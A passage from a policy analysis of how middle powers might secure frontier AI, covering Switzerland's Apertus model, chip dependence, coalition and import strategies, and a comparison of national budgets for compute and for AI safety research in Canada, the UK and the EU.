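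People have downloaded Apertus over four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the team knows of at least 70 deployments. Ticino is moving the translation of its administrative documents to Apertus, and its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages because it could see exactly what data the model had learned from. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* reports that journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their minds. However, the Zurich agency Liip told Swissinfo that it had not yet used Apertus for clients. Liip mainly cares whether the sources given to the model support every part of its answer. Apertus still trails commercial models on this aspect of reliability, and more chips would not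 necessarily close the gap.

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says the model is "not about competing with frontier models". It has done well by that standard, and it supports the arguments about privacy, language and skills. But it is a weak fallback for harder work, and a programmer who lost access to American models would do better with a downloaded copy of Qwen.

### Foreign chips and "sovereign" products

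Switzerland owns and runs Alps, but the chips are American, and it continued to depend on its suppliers after the chips arrived. A fault in Nvidia's driver, the software that controls the chips, made training speeds unpredictable, and the team worked with its suppliers on a workaround. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that a separate memory problem could be fully fixed only with a new driver. Coles and his colleagues on the paper include engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps.

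American chips can also come with conditions. Restrictions attached to American hardware limit which customers Saudi and Emirati data centres may serve, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026). The same analysis describes plans by the French company Mistral for sites across France that could draw up to 3 gigawatts. Mistral will get priority access to the computing power, but its partners in the venture include an Abu Dhabi investment company and Nvidia. Domestic data centres also face physical risks. The United Arab Emirates is reportedly reconsidering the design of its largest AI campus after Iranian attacks on data centres.

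The best reply from advocates of building is that a chip ban works slowly. Installed chips keep working after a ban, whereas a supplier can cut off access to a model in an afternoon. A country that could no longer buy new chips would fall further behind each year, but it would have that time to find another supplier or settle the dispute.

Governments also have to be careful about what vendors are selling them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) examines how Nvidia and the large cloud companies market "sovereign" products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that every country needs sovereign AI, and the company is working with more than ten governments to build it. In India, it has trained over 100,000 developers to use its products. Amazon and Microsoft offer European customers "sovereign clouds" that keep data inside the European Union,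 but the provider can still cut off the service and remains subject to American data-access laws such as the CLOUD Act. France's digital minister has called such partnerships "sovereignty-washing".

Yew and colleagues compare these arrangements with oil concessions in the Middle East. New contracts gave oil-producing countries more authority on paper, but the countries often lacked the expertise and access to check what the companies were doing. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because the oil companies were buying a resource from the host country, while the AI companies are selling one to it. The paper analyses marketing, so it does not show that customers of sovereign clouds have suffered. It does suggest three questions a ministry should ask before signing: who can switch the system off, who can read the data, and whether local staff could run it if the vendor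 left. Alps would do fairly well on these questions, while an American-owned cloud in Frankfurt would fail the first two. Advocates of building can therefore accept most of the critique and use it as an argument for public ownership.

### A frontier model for $500 billion

Leicht's *The Moonshot* works out what it would take for middle powers to own a frontier model. It assumes that frontier models give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, and that no ally can rely on the United States to share them. If so, a country has to own such a model at almost any price.

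No middle power could pay for building compute and models or withstand American pressure alone, so the first step is to form a coalition. Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and leave an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea, which bring talent and positions in the chip supply chain. Leicht doubts that those three would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees.

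The second step is to create an organisation that would work like a private company but get most of its money from national governments. It would hire a few outstanding researchers as leaders and absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere, without keeping those companies' structures. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to handle relations with the project, so that officials did not interfere with the engineering.

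The third step is funding, which Leicht estimates at about $500 billion over four years. Leicht does not add up the individual items, which total $486–511 billion.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power for the early stages | $25 billion |
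| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The largest item would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, over 100 times as many as Japan's Noetra plans to install. They would need 5–6 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. Leicht gets these figures by assuming that the project needs about as much compute as one leading American developer has already scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than that developer but would need more experiments to catch up.

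Leicht admits that these are rough guesses. For example, the budget sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to less than $5 billion over four years. Even if the total is wrong by a third, it is far beyond any national AI budget. Yet at $125 billion a year, it is only about a sixth of what four American companies expect to invest in 2026.

The chips would still come from Nvidia, and the United States could block the sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that American AI depends on if Washington stopped the chips. Nvidia needs those supplies, so it would have a reason to lobby for the project. The project would get much of its technical knowledge by paying employees of the American laboratories enough to leave and join it. Leicht expects that, if all this worked,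 the project would have a frontier model about two years after launch. Coalition governments would be the model's first customers, and they might have to push their own companies to use it too.

Leicht offers the essay both as a plan and as a possible *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that defeats an idea by showing where it leads. Some readers will take the plan to their ministers, and others will conclude that nobody will ever carry it out. Leicht expects that nobody will, and prefers to negotiate access to American models while that is still possible. The essay is most useful as a test of other proposals. For example, if a government says it wants a sovereign frontier model but budgets $2 billion, either it has found a much cheaper method or it is not serious about building one.

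### The Oxford Martin blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. Its 29 authors include Bengio and several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It argues that suppliers can exploit middle powers that depend on foreign models, while middle powers that avoid those models fall behind. A partnership could avoid both problems because countries can split the cost of training a model and then each pay for their own inference. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies.

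Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure was already some 27 times the assumed cost of the main Apertus run. They project that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They think the partners already have much of what is needed. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and the European Union planned five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

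Both resources are weaker than they appear. Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips, a sixth of Leicht's total, and the European Union was still tendering for them in 2026. The figure of 87 researchers includes everyone born outside the two leading countries, even those who have worked in California for twenty years. It does not show how many would move back or how many have trained a very large model.

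The two cost estimates differ mainly because they cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues give the price of one training run and one cluster, and note that a leading laboratory may pay for several of each in a year. Leicht estimates the cost of a whole company for four years, including experiments, staff and keeping voters' support. Leicht also wrote seven months later, after American spending had risen sharply.

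Abecassis and colleagues hope that better methods can replace some of the chips, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht answers that the well-known low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run. According to the blueprint's notes, sufficient computing power means American chips in practice, and the plan assumes continued access to them. Leicht, however, expects the United States to try to stop the project once it looks likely to succeed.

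Another disagreement is over whether a project that misses the frontier would be worth starting. Leicht thinks it would not. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because it would still leave its members with skilled engineers, good datasets and better public services. It might also produce more reliable models, which they think high-value industries need and lack. But they agree that only a model competitive with the frontier would end the dependency. A country can get the other benefits for much less money. Switzerland, for example, trained engineers and published a large dataset for far less than $20 billion.

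### Separate offers to members

When a country leaves a coalition, the remaining members have to pay more, which makes further departures more likely. Suppose five countries share Leicht's $500 billion equally, at $100 billion each. If one leaves, the other four have to pay $125 billion each, and if another follows, the remaining three have to pay $167 billion each. The United States could therefore weaken the coalition by offering just one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks Britain is the most likely target, and Bessent's reported message in Tokyo suggests that Washington already makes offers of this kind.

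Leicht proposes to deter members from leaving. They would irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, and a country that left early would lose its share of the company. This would help after the treaty was signed, but it would also make governments more reluctant to sign. The threat to withhold ASML's machines has a similar weakness. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that such threats work only if the countries making them can withstand American retaliation, which could extend to trade and defence.

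Other proposals start smaller. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate, and calls for Britain, which Leicht considers the most likely to defect, to help them do so. *Against Comparative Advantage* recommends separate national laboratories that share work informally and could merge later, which avoids an early argument about who pays and who benefits. Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* proposes a 36-month programme in which a few countries would jointly own computing power, data and models and test them on tasks such as monitoring biological threats. The United States would have little reason to break up a project that small, but the project would not give its members a frontier model.

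## The case for buying foreign models and concentrating on their use

A country that wants its own frontier model needs an enormous budget and partners who will stay together under American pressure. Advocates of buying say a country can avoid both problems by importing the leading models, as most countries import oil. The Tony Blair Institute argues that failing to use the best systems is one of the greatest threats to sovereignty, because countries without them will come to depend on countries that have them. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* makes the most detailed case for importing.

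### Why the best models might matter

Leicht argues that falling behind could do harm in several ways, though he does not claim that every office needs the most capable model. If AI speeds up competition and narrows margins, companies will need models about as good as their competitors'. High-frequency traders already spend heavily to gain microseconds on one another, and Leicht expects more industries to work like that. Governments will face a flood of AI-generated regulatory filings, legal challenges and fake media, and officials with weaker tools could lose control of what they regulate. In defence, attackers will get nearly the best models by stealing them, getting round their safeguards or downloading open-weight ones.

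The defence argument is the strongest, because hackers and defenders search the same software for the same flaws, and a lead of a few weeks can decide who finds them first. The economic argument depends more on the industry. In June 2026, Leicht told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that discovering a new material a few months early may not matter if production takes two years to start. The lead would matter more once automated factories shortened that delay.

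Leicht thinks the gap in money and computing power makes it very unlikely that a middle power could build a frontier model. *Import Imperatives* also warns against relying on national companies whose models are somewhat behind the frontier. Such projects fail slowly, so a minister who has put several hundred million into one will keep hearing that it is going well, and may put off negotiating for foreign models until it is too late. The government may also push its offices to use the domestic product. Leicht jokes that French civil servants begin every meeting by struggling with a home-grown video tool and then switch to the phone. Leicht would still give these companies limited support, as long as it did not hinder imports.

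### Securing the supply

Most imported AI arrives through open-weight models, consumer subscriptions and APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. Leicht considers all three too unreliable for a whole economy to depend on. Developers can stop publishing open models, and young companies often change their prices and products. Governments should therefore negotiate framework agreements with the main developers. Each agreement would supply the government directly and set guarantees for private firms' contracts.

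The agreements, and the policies around them, would have to deal with risks of very different severity.

| Risk | Protection |
|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or offers a weaker model | Software and data centres that work with several suppliers' models |
| The supplier runs short of chips and serves other customers first | Providers in several countries, and perhaps more domestic compute |
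| A foreign government stops the supply | Secure domestic data centres for national security, and a less capable model from a dependable ally |

Countries can store months of oil, but they cannot store AI answers in advance, so an interruption takes effect at once. Leicht advises governments to decide which risk they want to address before spending money. A national data centre is an expensive response to a price rise, and software that can switch between two American models is useless if the US government cuts off both.

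Agreements can also break down. Leicht thought much of the Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States pointed in the right direction, but it stalled. American negotiators brought food-safety standards into the talks in December 2025, Leicht told 80,000 Hours, and OpenAI went back on its part of the data-centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A country that imports models therefore needs to provide something the other side would not want to lose.

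### Owning a bottleneck

One source of bargaining strength is a bottleneck, a part of the supply chain that others cannot easily replace, such as ASML's machines. In an earlier essay, Leicht looks for bottlenecks at the other end of the chain, where somebody still has to make the physical products that AI may design, such as better vaccines or robots.

The essay treats AI as a multiplier of industrial capacity. Suppose American industry produces 100 units and AI raises its output by half, to 150. If allies that also produce 100 units had the same AI, the combined output would be 300. To reach 300 alone, the United States would need AI that tripled its output. If Washington is worried about Chinese manufacturing, it therefore has a reason to share its models with Germany and Japan.

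Leicht gave 80,000 Hours the example of a robot factory connected to an American frontier model. The model suggests a change to a component, workers adjust the production line, and sensors report whether the change worked. The model then uses the results to suggest the next change. Leicht thinks such a factory may be almost as hard to build as the model. The factory needs production lines that workers can rearrange quickly, and laws that let it send data to the American developer. Without these, an American company might find it easier to build a new factory at home.

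Owners may also sell such factories before realising their value. Leicht wants governments to screen foreign takeovers, including any by Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus. Chatham House recommends legal powers to block the sale of strategic AI assets.

Advocates disagree about how openly countries should use their control of a bottleneck. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supplies to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. An essay from the research group Forethought argues that middle powers should be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses to share frontier models, though it admits that this is far outside what politicians currently consider acceptable. Countries that did this could also lose American military protection. Asking for access as part of an ordinary trade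 is more plausible, because the United States already has a reason to keep important suppliers on its side.

### Hosting data centres in exchange for access

A country that controls no bottleneck in the AI supply chain can offer American companies sites for data centres. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that a large consumer market gives a country less influence over AI companies than it had over earlier software companies, because serving another AI customer uses scarce chips, while selling another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. A country that adds computing capacity has more to offer. American developers also find it increasingly hard to build data centres at home because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

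Under Leicht's proposed deal, the host country would provide a site, power and permits so that a data centre of about one gigawatt could open within one to two years. In return, the AI developer would guarantee commercial parity, meaning that businesses in the host country could buy any model that American businesses could. If Anthropic had such a data centre in Britain, for example, British firms would get each new model when American firms did. The American companies would pay for the data centre, which would cost roughly $50 billion at the prices in Leicht's budget for a joint frontier project.

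If the developer broke the agreement, the host could cut off the electricity and leave the company's chips idle. Leicht prefers contracts with companies to treaties with Washington, which tends to link technology agreements to unrelated disputes. Companies with billions of dollars invested abroad would also have a reason to lobby against new export restrictions.

As of June 2026, Leicht knew of no deal that included the full exchange. The United Arab Emirates had struggled just to get permission to import the chips, so it could not ask for much else. In Norway, OpenAI partly withdrew from a Stargate project, which became a Microsoft project. Australia has a memorandum with Anthropic, which is exploring investment in data centres and energy there, according to w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment*. That falls far short of guaranteeing access, but it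 gives Australia an opportunity to ask for it.

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that such a deal would offer limited protection. Leicht calls the episode a red herring because Americans lost access too, so parity held. But Brookings reports that the American order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, and that the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. If it had been able to, Americans could have kept the models while foreigners lost them, which is what a parity clause is supposed to prevent. Cutting off the power in response would only have punished a company for obeying its own government. Leicht accepts that hosting helps less with models that Washington restricts for security reasons. To get those, allied firms would also have to meet American standards on cybersecurity and links to China.

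Hosts also have to build quickly. In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Leicht argued that Gulf states could become major exporters of computing power because they have plenty of energy and can ignore political opposition, but that high energy prices and regulatory barriers would prevent the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea from doing so. Hosting a single gigawatt is much easier than becoming a major exporter, but the same obstacles slow it down. Countries with cheap power and quick permits are therefore better placed to make such a deal than many of the countries that want one.

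### Putting the models to use

Access to a model is worth little until people use it. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, published in 2026 by a London defence think tank, argues that models close to the best are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, from manufacturing to health care, if organisations build them into everyday work. This conflicts with Leicht's case for the best models. If RUSI is right, importing models becomes much easier, because a country has more suppliers to choose from and less to fear from losing any one of them.

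RUSI proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada, which both have strong research but often struggle to turn it into working products. A jointly funded accelerator would pay for military AI that is ready to deploy, including projects that private investors avoid. The two governments would buy AI together to get better prices, and would align their standards and certification so that companies could sell in both countries more easily. They would also share testing, and their armed forces would try out systems in joint war games, with the results influencing what they bought. A new visa would let engineers move between the two countries, and Canada would copy Britain's higher pay for technical civil servants. Other allies could join later. The proposal does not include a budget.

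Brookings is more selective about where to use AI and calls for far more spending. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on robots and other industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, water systems, railways, ports and telecommunications. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so middle powers would lose if they competed on price. But buyers in these sectors care more about how reliable a system is, who operates it and which country's law applies than about price. A regulator may refuse to let a Chinese controller run part of a power grid, however cheap it is.

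Participating governments would create a market by committing a fixed share of their purchasing in certain categories, and European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers could compete for contracts from one another's governments. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. One percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Suppliers can borrow against firm orders, as Airbus did with its launch orders, and early use would give them operating data that competitors lack. International trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so governments would have to rely partly on exceptions for national security.

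The Brookings plan only partly supports buying foreign models. It would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years and would pay for compute and shared models as well as deployment. It would also use American or Chinese open-weight models where engineers can adapt them cheaply and securely. The advantage would come mainly from the data and engineering around the model, which a country can have even if it imports the model.

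### How much science adoption needs

Advocates of adoption also want testing and assurance. RUSI argues that adoption depends on safety, and proposes combining the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute with that of its Canadian counterparts. Brookings lists testing among the tasks that countries should share, and the Tony Blair Institute wants governments to employ people who can evaluate AI systems. They disagree with Yilmaz and colleagues mainly over whether to fund applied or basic work.

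Suppose ten hospitals want to use an American model to decide which X-rays a doctor should see first. An advocate of adoption would fund a trial, a common standard and inspectors to enforce it. Yilmaz and colleagues would also fund mathematicians to work out when the trial's results will hold at an eleventh hospital with different patients and machines. This work would take longer than the trial, but the resulting theory could help every hospital.

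They also differ over the amount. RUSI presents a small British-Canadian initiative on alignment as a proof of concept for more joint testing, while Canada and Germany have offered LawZero alone up to C$300 million. The Brookings plan may need more research than it suggests, because its coalition would sell systems partly on their reliability, and a guaranteed order won't help if engineers don't know how to make the systems reliable.

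### Dependence, scarce bottlenecks and lost income

Critics object that a country that imports models remains dependent on its suppliers, however well it negotiates. *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most*, an article on the Australian security-policy site The Strategist, argues that "agency that depends on bargaining is not sovereignty". *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, on the same site, calls for foreign companies to reserve part of their Australian data-centre capacity for local use, and for Australia to build its own model as well.

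Advocates of buying reply that countries that build their own models are dependent too, because they need American chips. Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security and an allied model to fall back on. Both sides therefore accept that some services need protection from a foreign cut-off, but they disagree about how many. Importing everything else is reasonable if only defence and a few critical systems need protection, but a country that includes most hospitals and government offices needs much more domestic compute.

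Another objection is that few countries have a bottleneck as valuable as ASML. *The Future's Not Set* describes a proposal by Judith Dada to combine several weaker bottlenecks, including South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and German industrial data. Like a joint frontier project, this coalition could lose members to separate deals with the United States, but the remaining members would not have to pay more. More countries can host data centres than can own a bottleneck, although each would get worse terms as others made similar offers.

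The objection that the gains will flow abroad is harder to answer. Suppose a German insurer employs 100 clerks at €50,000 each, and the state collects 40% of their pay, or €2 million, in taxes and contributions. The insurer replaces them with an American AI service that costs €1 million. Its profit rises by €4 million, and a 30% tax on that brings in €1.2 million. The state is €800,000 worse off, even before it pays unemployment benefits. If all the clerks find similar jobs, the state is €1.2 million better off.

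Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers cannot tax AI developers as easily as the United States can. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) ask how these countries will support their citizens if income moves from wages to capital and to the places where companies build AI, but they treat the question as unresolved.

Forethought gives a more hopeful answer. It argues that AI creates economic value only when combined with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Companies that invent general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the gains, and competition between AI developers may drive down prices. In the insurance example, the German side keeps €4 million of the €5 million saving because the service is cheap. If a single supplier could charge €4 million, the German side would keep only €1 million.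 Good open-weight models therefore benefit an importing country even if its companies rarely use them, because these models limit what American suppliers can charge.

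## What governments spend on compute and on reliability research

In their national strategies, most governments promise domestic compute, trustworthy AI and wider use of AI, so their budgets show their priorities more clearly than the strategies do. But the largest budget figures are often the least informative, and budgets are hard to compare between countries.

### Reading an AI budget

Governments often announce the same money twice. Canada's 2025 budget proposed C$925.6 million over five years for large public AI infrastructure. But according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI, the government had already set aside C$800 million of that, so less than 14% of the total was new.

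Other totals mix public and private money. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, nearly all of it from companies and foreign investment funds. Britain is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The credits probably cost the two companies much less than £200 million, and the laboratory cannot pay salaries with them.

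Targets cause a different problem, because a government can announce one without funding it. In their November 2026 report on 47 countries and territories, Liu and Turobov sort policies into six types: a government can fund, restrict, require, monitor or make easier an activity, or merely aspire to it. Funding means committing public money through subsidies, investment or purchases, while aspiring means stating a goal without saying how to reach it. A target for megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 is usually an aspiration, even when it appears next to a budget.

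The table below includes only public money. "Compute" covers chips, data centres and subsidies for computing time. The research column covers AI security institutes and programmes whose stated purpose is to make AI safer, more reliable or easier to understand. It excludes general AI research, some of which is relevant, and projects that use AI against other dangers, such as the British biological laboratory. "Not separated" means the money is part of a larger total.

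| Country | Public money for compute | Public money for reliability, interpretability or safety research | Period | Who may use the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Over C$2bn, plus C$700m | C$50m, plus C$50m, plus a share of up to C$300m for LawZero | From 2024; no end date for the 2026 money | Researchers, small firms, data-centre customers |
| United Kingdom | Up to £1.26bn, plus up to £750m for a general scientific supercomputer | £240m, plus £120m | 2026/27 to 2029/30; no period for the £120m | Researchers, small firms |
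| European Union | Up to €10bn for gigafactories | €9m in safety contracts; research grants not separated | Contracts from 2025; gigafactory tender in 2026 | Companies, researchers, public bodies |
| France | Part of about €2.5bn for AI | Not separated | Under the France 2030 investment plan | Researchers; start-ups doing open research |
| Germany | Part of €5bn for AI | A share of up to C$300m for LawZero | To 2025; LawZero from 2026 | Researchers, companies |
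| Japan | Part of ¥10tn for chips and AI | Not separated | To fiscal year 2030 | Varies by project |
| South Korea | Part of about ₩10tn for AI | Not separated | 2026 only | Companies, universities, research institutes |
| India | ₹45.6bn | ₹0.2bn | Five years from 2024 | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies |
| Singapore | Up to S$500m | S$50m, plus part of S$1bn for AI research | Compute from 2024; research 2025 to 2030 | Public and private sectors |
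| Australia | No new national fund in the 2025 plan | A$30m | From 2026 | Mainly researchers, on existing machines |

The totals cannot be used to rank the countries, because South Korea's figure covers one year, while Japan's runs to 2030 and includes chip factories. Only Canada and Britain publish enough detail to trace the money from announcement to recipient.

### Canada

Canada promised its compute money in two rounds. The first was C$2 billion in the 2024 budget. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada divides that money into these programmes.

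| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputer | C$705m | A Canadian-owned machine |
| AI Compute Challenge | C$700m | Support for private AI infrastructure |
| AI Compute Access Fund | Up to C$300m | Help with companies' computing bills |
| Upgrades to existing facilities | C$200m | Computing for AI institutes, universities and health data |
| Secure computing facility | C$95m | A machine led by two federal bodies |

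The supercomputer and the secure facility together cost C$800 million. The 2025 budget includes the same amount, so it is probably the same money.

In the second round, which came with the national strategy in June 2026, the Government of Canada promised another C$700 million for the Compute Access Fund, which would bring the fund to C$1 billion. The new money is for small and medium-sized companies and is separate from the C$700 million for the Compute Challenge. In May 2026, the government allocated the fund's first C$66 million to 44 projects, an average of C$1.5 million each. At that average, the enlarged fund could support about 670 projects.

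The strategy also promises a "world-leading" public supercomputer by 2031 for researchers and smaller companies, but doesn't state its cost. This is probably the same machine that already had C$705 million in funding, so counting it again would overstate the new spending.

Most of the planned capacity would come from private investors. The strategy cites an estimate that Canadian commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. When the government asked for proposals for data centres of more than 100 megawatts, it received over 160. The partnerships it is now finalising would provide 850 megawatts by 2030 and might later grow to 2.3 gigawatts, at a cost in the tens of billions of dollars. The government plans to attract investors partly by running its own computing work at the sites. If that succeeds, Canada will get far more compute than its budget could buy, but the 850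 megawatts is still a proposal from companies, and the government has not yet paid for it.

Canada spends much less on safety research than on compute. The 2024 budget provided C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened that November. The institute pays outside researchers through CIFAR and runs its own projects through the National Research Council. The 2026 strategy gives the institute another C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and test models. It gives the Compute Access Fund 14 times as much new money. Over both rounds, compute has received at least C$2.7 billion and the institute C$100 million, a ratio of at least 27 to 1.

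Both ratios leave out some of Canada's spending on relevant research. The strategy would increase the number of research chairs funded through CIFAR from 130 to nearly 200 and strengthen the three national AI institutes, Mila, Amii and Vector. Some of those researchers work on reliability or interpretability, but the strategy does not reserve any of the new chairs for these subjects. Canada has also put about C$742 million into its older national research strategy since 2017, without giving a separate figure for work on dependable AI.

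The joint Canadian and German grant to LawZero, of up to C$300 million, makes a larger difference. If Canada paid half, its new money for safety research in 2026 would rise to C$200 million, and the Compute Access Fund's increase would be 3.5 times as large instead of 14 times. If Canada paid the full amount, the increase would still be twice as large. Spending on compute and on safety research also overlaps, because LawZero will spend some of its money on computing and safety researchers will be able to apply for time on the public supercomputer.

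Several items besides compute are also larger than the safety institute's increase. The strategy includes C$500 million for helping companies adopt AI through regional development agencies, C$200 million for using AI in health care and another C$500 million for investing in promising technology companies. A programme that helps artists use AI gets C$50 million, the same as the safety institute. A small transfer from almost any part of the strategy could therefore fund what Yilmaz and colleagues argue for, without taking anything from sovereign compute.

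Spending on testing and certification is harder to assess. The government plans a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme, which would help buyers identify trustworthy products, and will renew funding for AI standards, but it has not said how much it will spend on either. These are the parts of the strategy closest to what a hospital or procurement officer needs.

### The United Kingdom

Britain set aside £2 billion for its AI action plan from 2026/27 to 2029/30, Highways Magazine reported. The sum includes £240 million for the AI Security Institute and up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If the unit receives the full £500 million, £1.26 billion remains for everything else, including a twentyfold expansion of Britain's public computers for AI research. Only part of that will go to compute, because it also has to cover university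 courses, fellowships and a fund for using AI in the public sector. The government has not published an exact split. It has separately promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh that will serve all the sciences.

DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that runs the AI Security Institute, budgeted £240 million to "maintain current operations" at the institute over four years. That is £60 million a year, down from £66 million in 2025/26. With 2% inflation, the final year's £60 million would be worth about £57 million in 2026/27 prices. The institute's budget would still be roughly ten times that of its Canadian counterpart, whose first grant works out at C$10 million a year.

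In October 2026, the government changed course and gave the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury does not say what period the money covers, but if the institute spends it all by 2029/30, its average annual budget will rise from £60 million to £90 million. The Sovereign AI Unit's fund received half as much, £60 million, in the same package. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, puts the package's total at more than £600 million. Much of that pays for using AI to defend against hackers and disease rather than for making AI itself more reliable.

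Before October, Britain's spending ceiling for AI compute was about five times the institute's budget. With the extra money, it is 3.5 times the budget, or nearly six times if the Edinburgh supercomputer is included. Britain still spends more on compute than on safety research, but the imbalance is much smaller than Canada's was in June.

#### The Alignment Project

Demand for funding from the Alignment Project, the institute's largest outside research programme, has far exceeded the number of grants. The programme began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports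 more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. One supports LawZero's Scientist AI. Another pays economists, including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, to apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. A third goes to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a different way to train models. Training can end in many solutions that score equally well, and with current methods it is hard to predict which one a model will reach. With the Stanford method, the outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which would make them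 easier to predict and perhaps to steer.

Some of the £27 million is private money. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. The fund is therefore not all British public spending, and adding it to the national budgets in the table would count some money twice.

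About one application in thirteen succeeded. The shortlist is better evidence of quality than the number of applications, since people apply for any grant that is available. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the average amount would have cost about £18 million, less than 4% of the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million. Reviewers presumably had good reasons to reject some of them, but a government that wanted to expand this research quickly could have done so without waiting for new researchers to train.

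In February 2026, the government promised a second round of the programme for the summer. The institute has since said on the website of *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It also has a smaller Challenge Fund, with £5 million for grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Irregular funding matters more for research than for chips, because a university will hesitate to hire a mathematician for ten years on the basis of a single payment, even though that is enough to buy a computer.

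#### Public computers and the Sovereign AI Unit

Britain's largest public AI computer is Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, about half as many as Switzerland's Alps. Academic researchers and small companies can apply for time on it. Britain's action plan, as Chatham House describes it, divides compute into three tiers: machines the state owns or allocates, private machines in Britain, and machines abroad that Britain can use through partners. Almost all public money for compute goes into the first tier.

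The Sovereign AI Unit works more like a venture-capital firm than a project to build a national model. DSIT set it up in November 2025 with up to £500 million. It invests in British companies, including Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and uses AI to design drugs (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). The spending is therefore industrial policy rather than compute or safety research, and the government may get some of it back if the companies do well.

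Britain's general research budget is another reason to treat any ratio with caution. UKRI, the main public research funder, will spend a record £1.6 billion on AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. UKRI plans major investments in mathematics and computer science, and some of that work could be the kind of research Yilmaz and colleagues want from Canada. But the total includes work UKRI does for DSIT, so adding it to the £2 billion could count the same money twice. ARIA, a separate agency that funds high-risk research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems.

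### The European Union, France and Germany

If the European Union builds all seven of its planned gigafactories, its €10 billion will come to about €1.4 billion for each. Private partners are supposed to provide the rest of the money. The EU also runs a network of smaller "AI factories" around its public supercomputers, where start-ups, small companies and researchers can apply for computing time.

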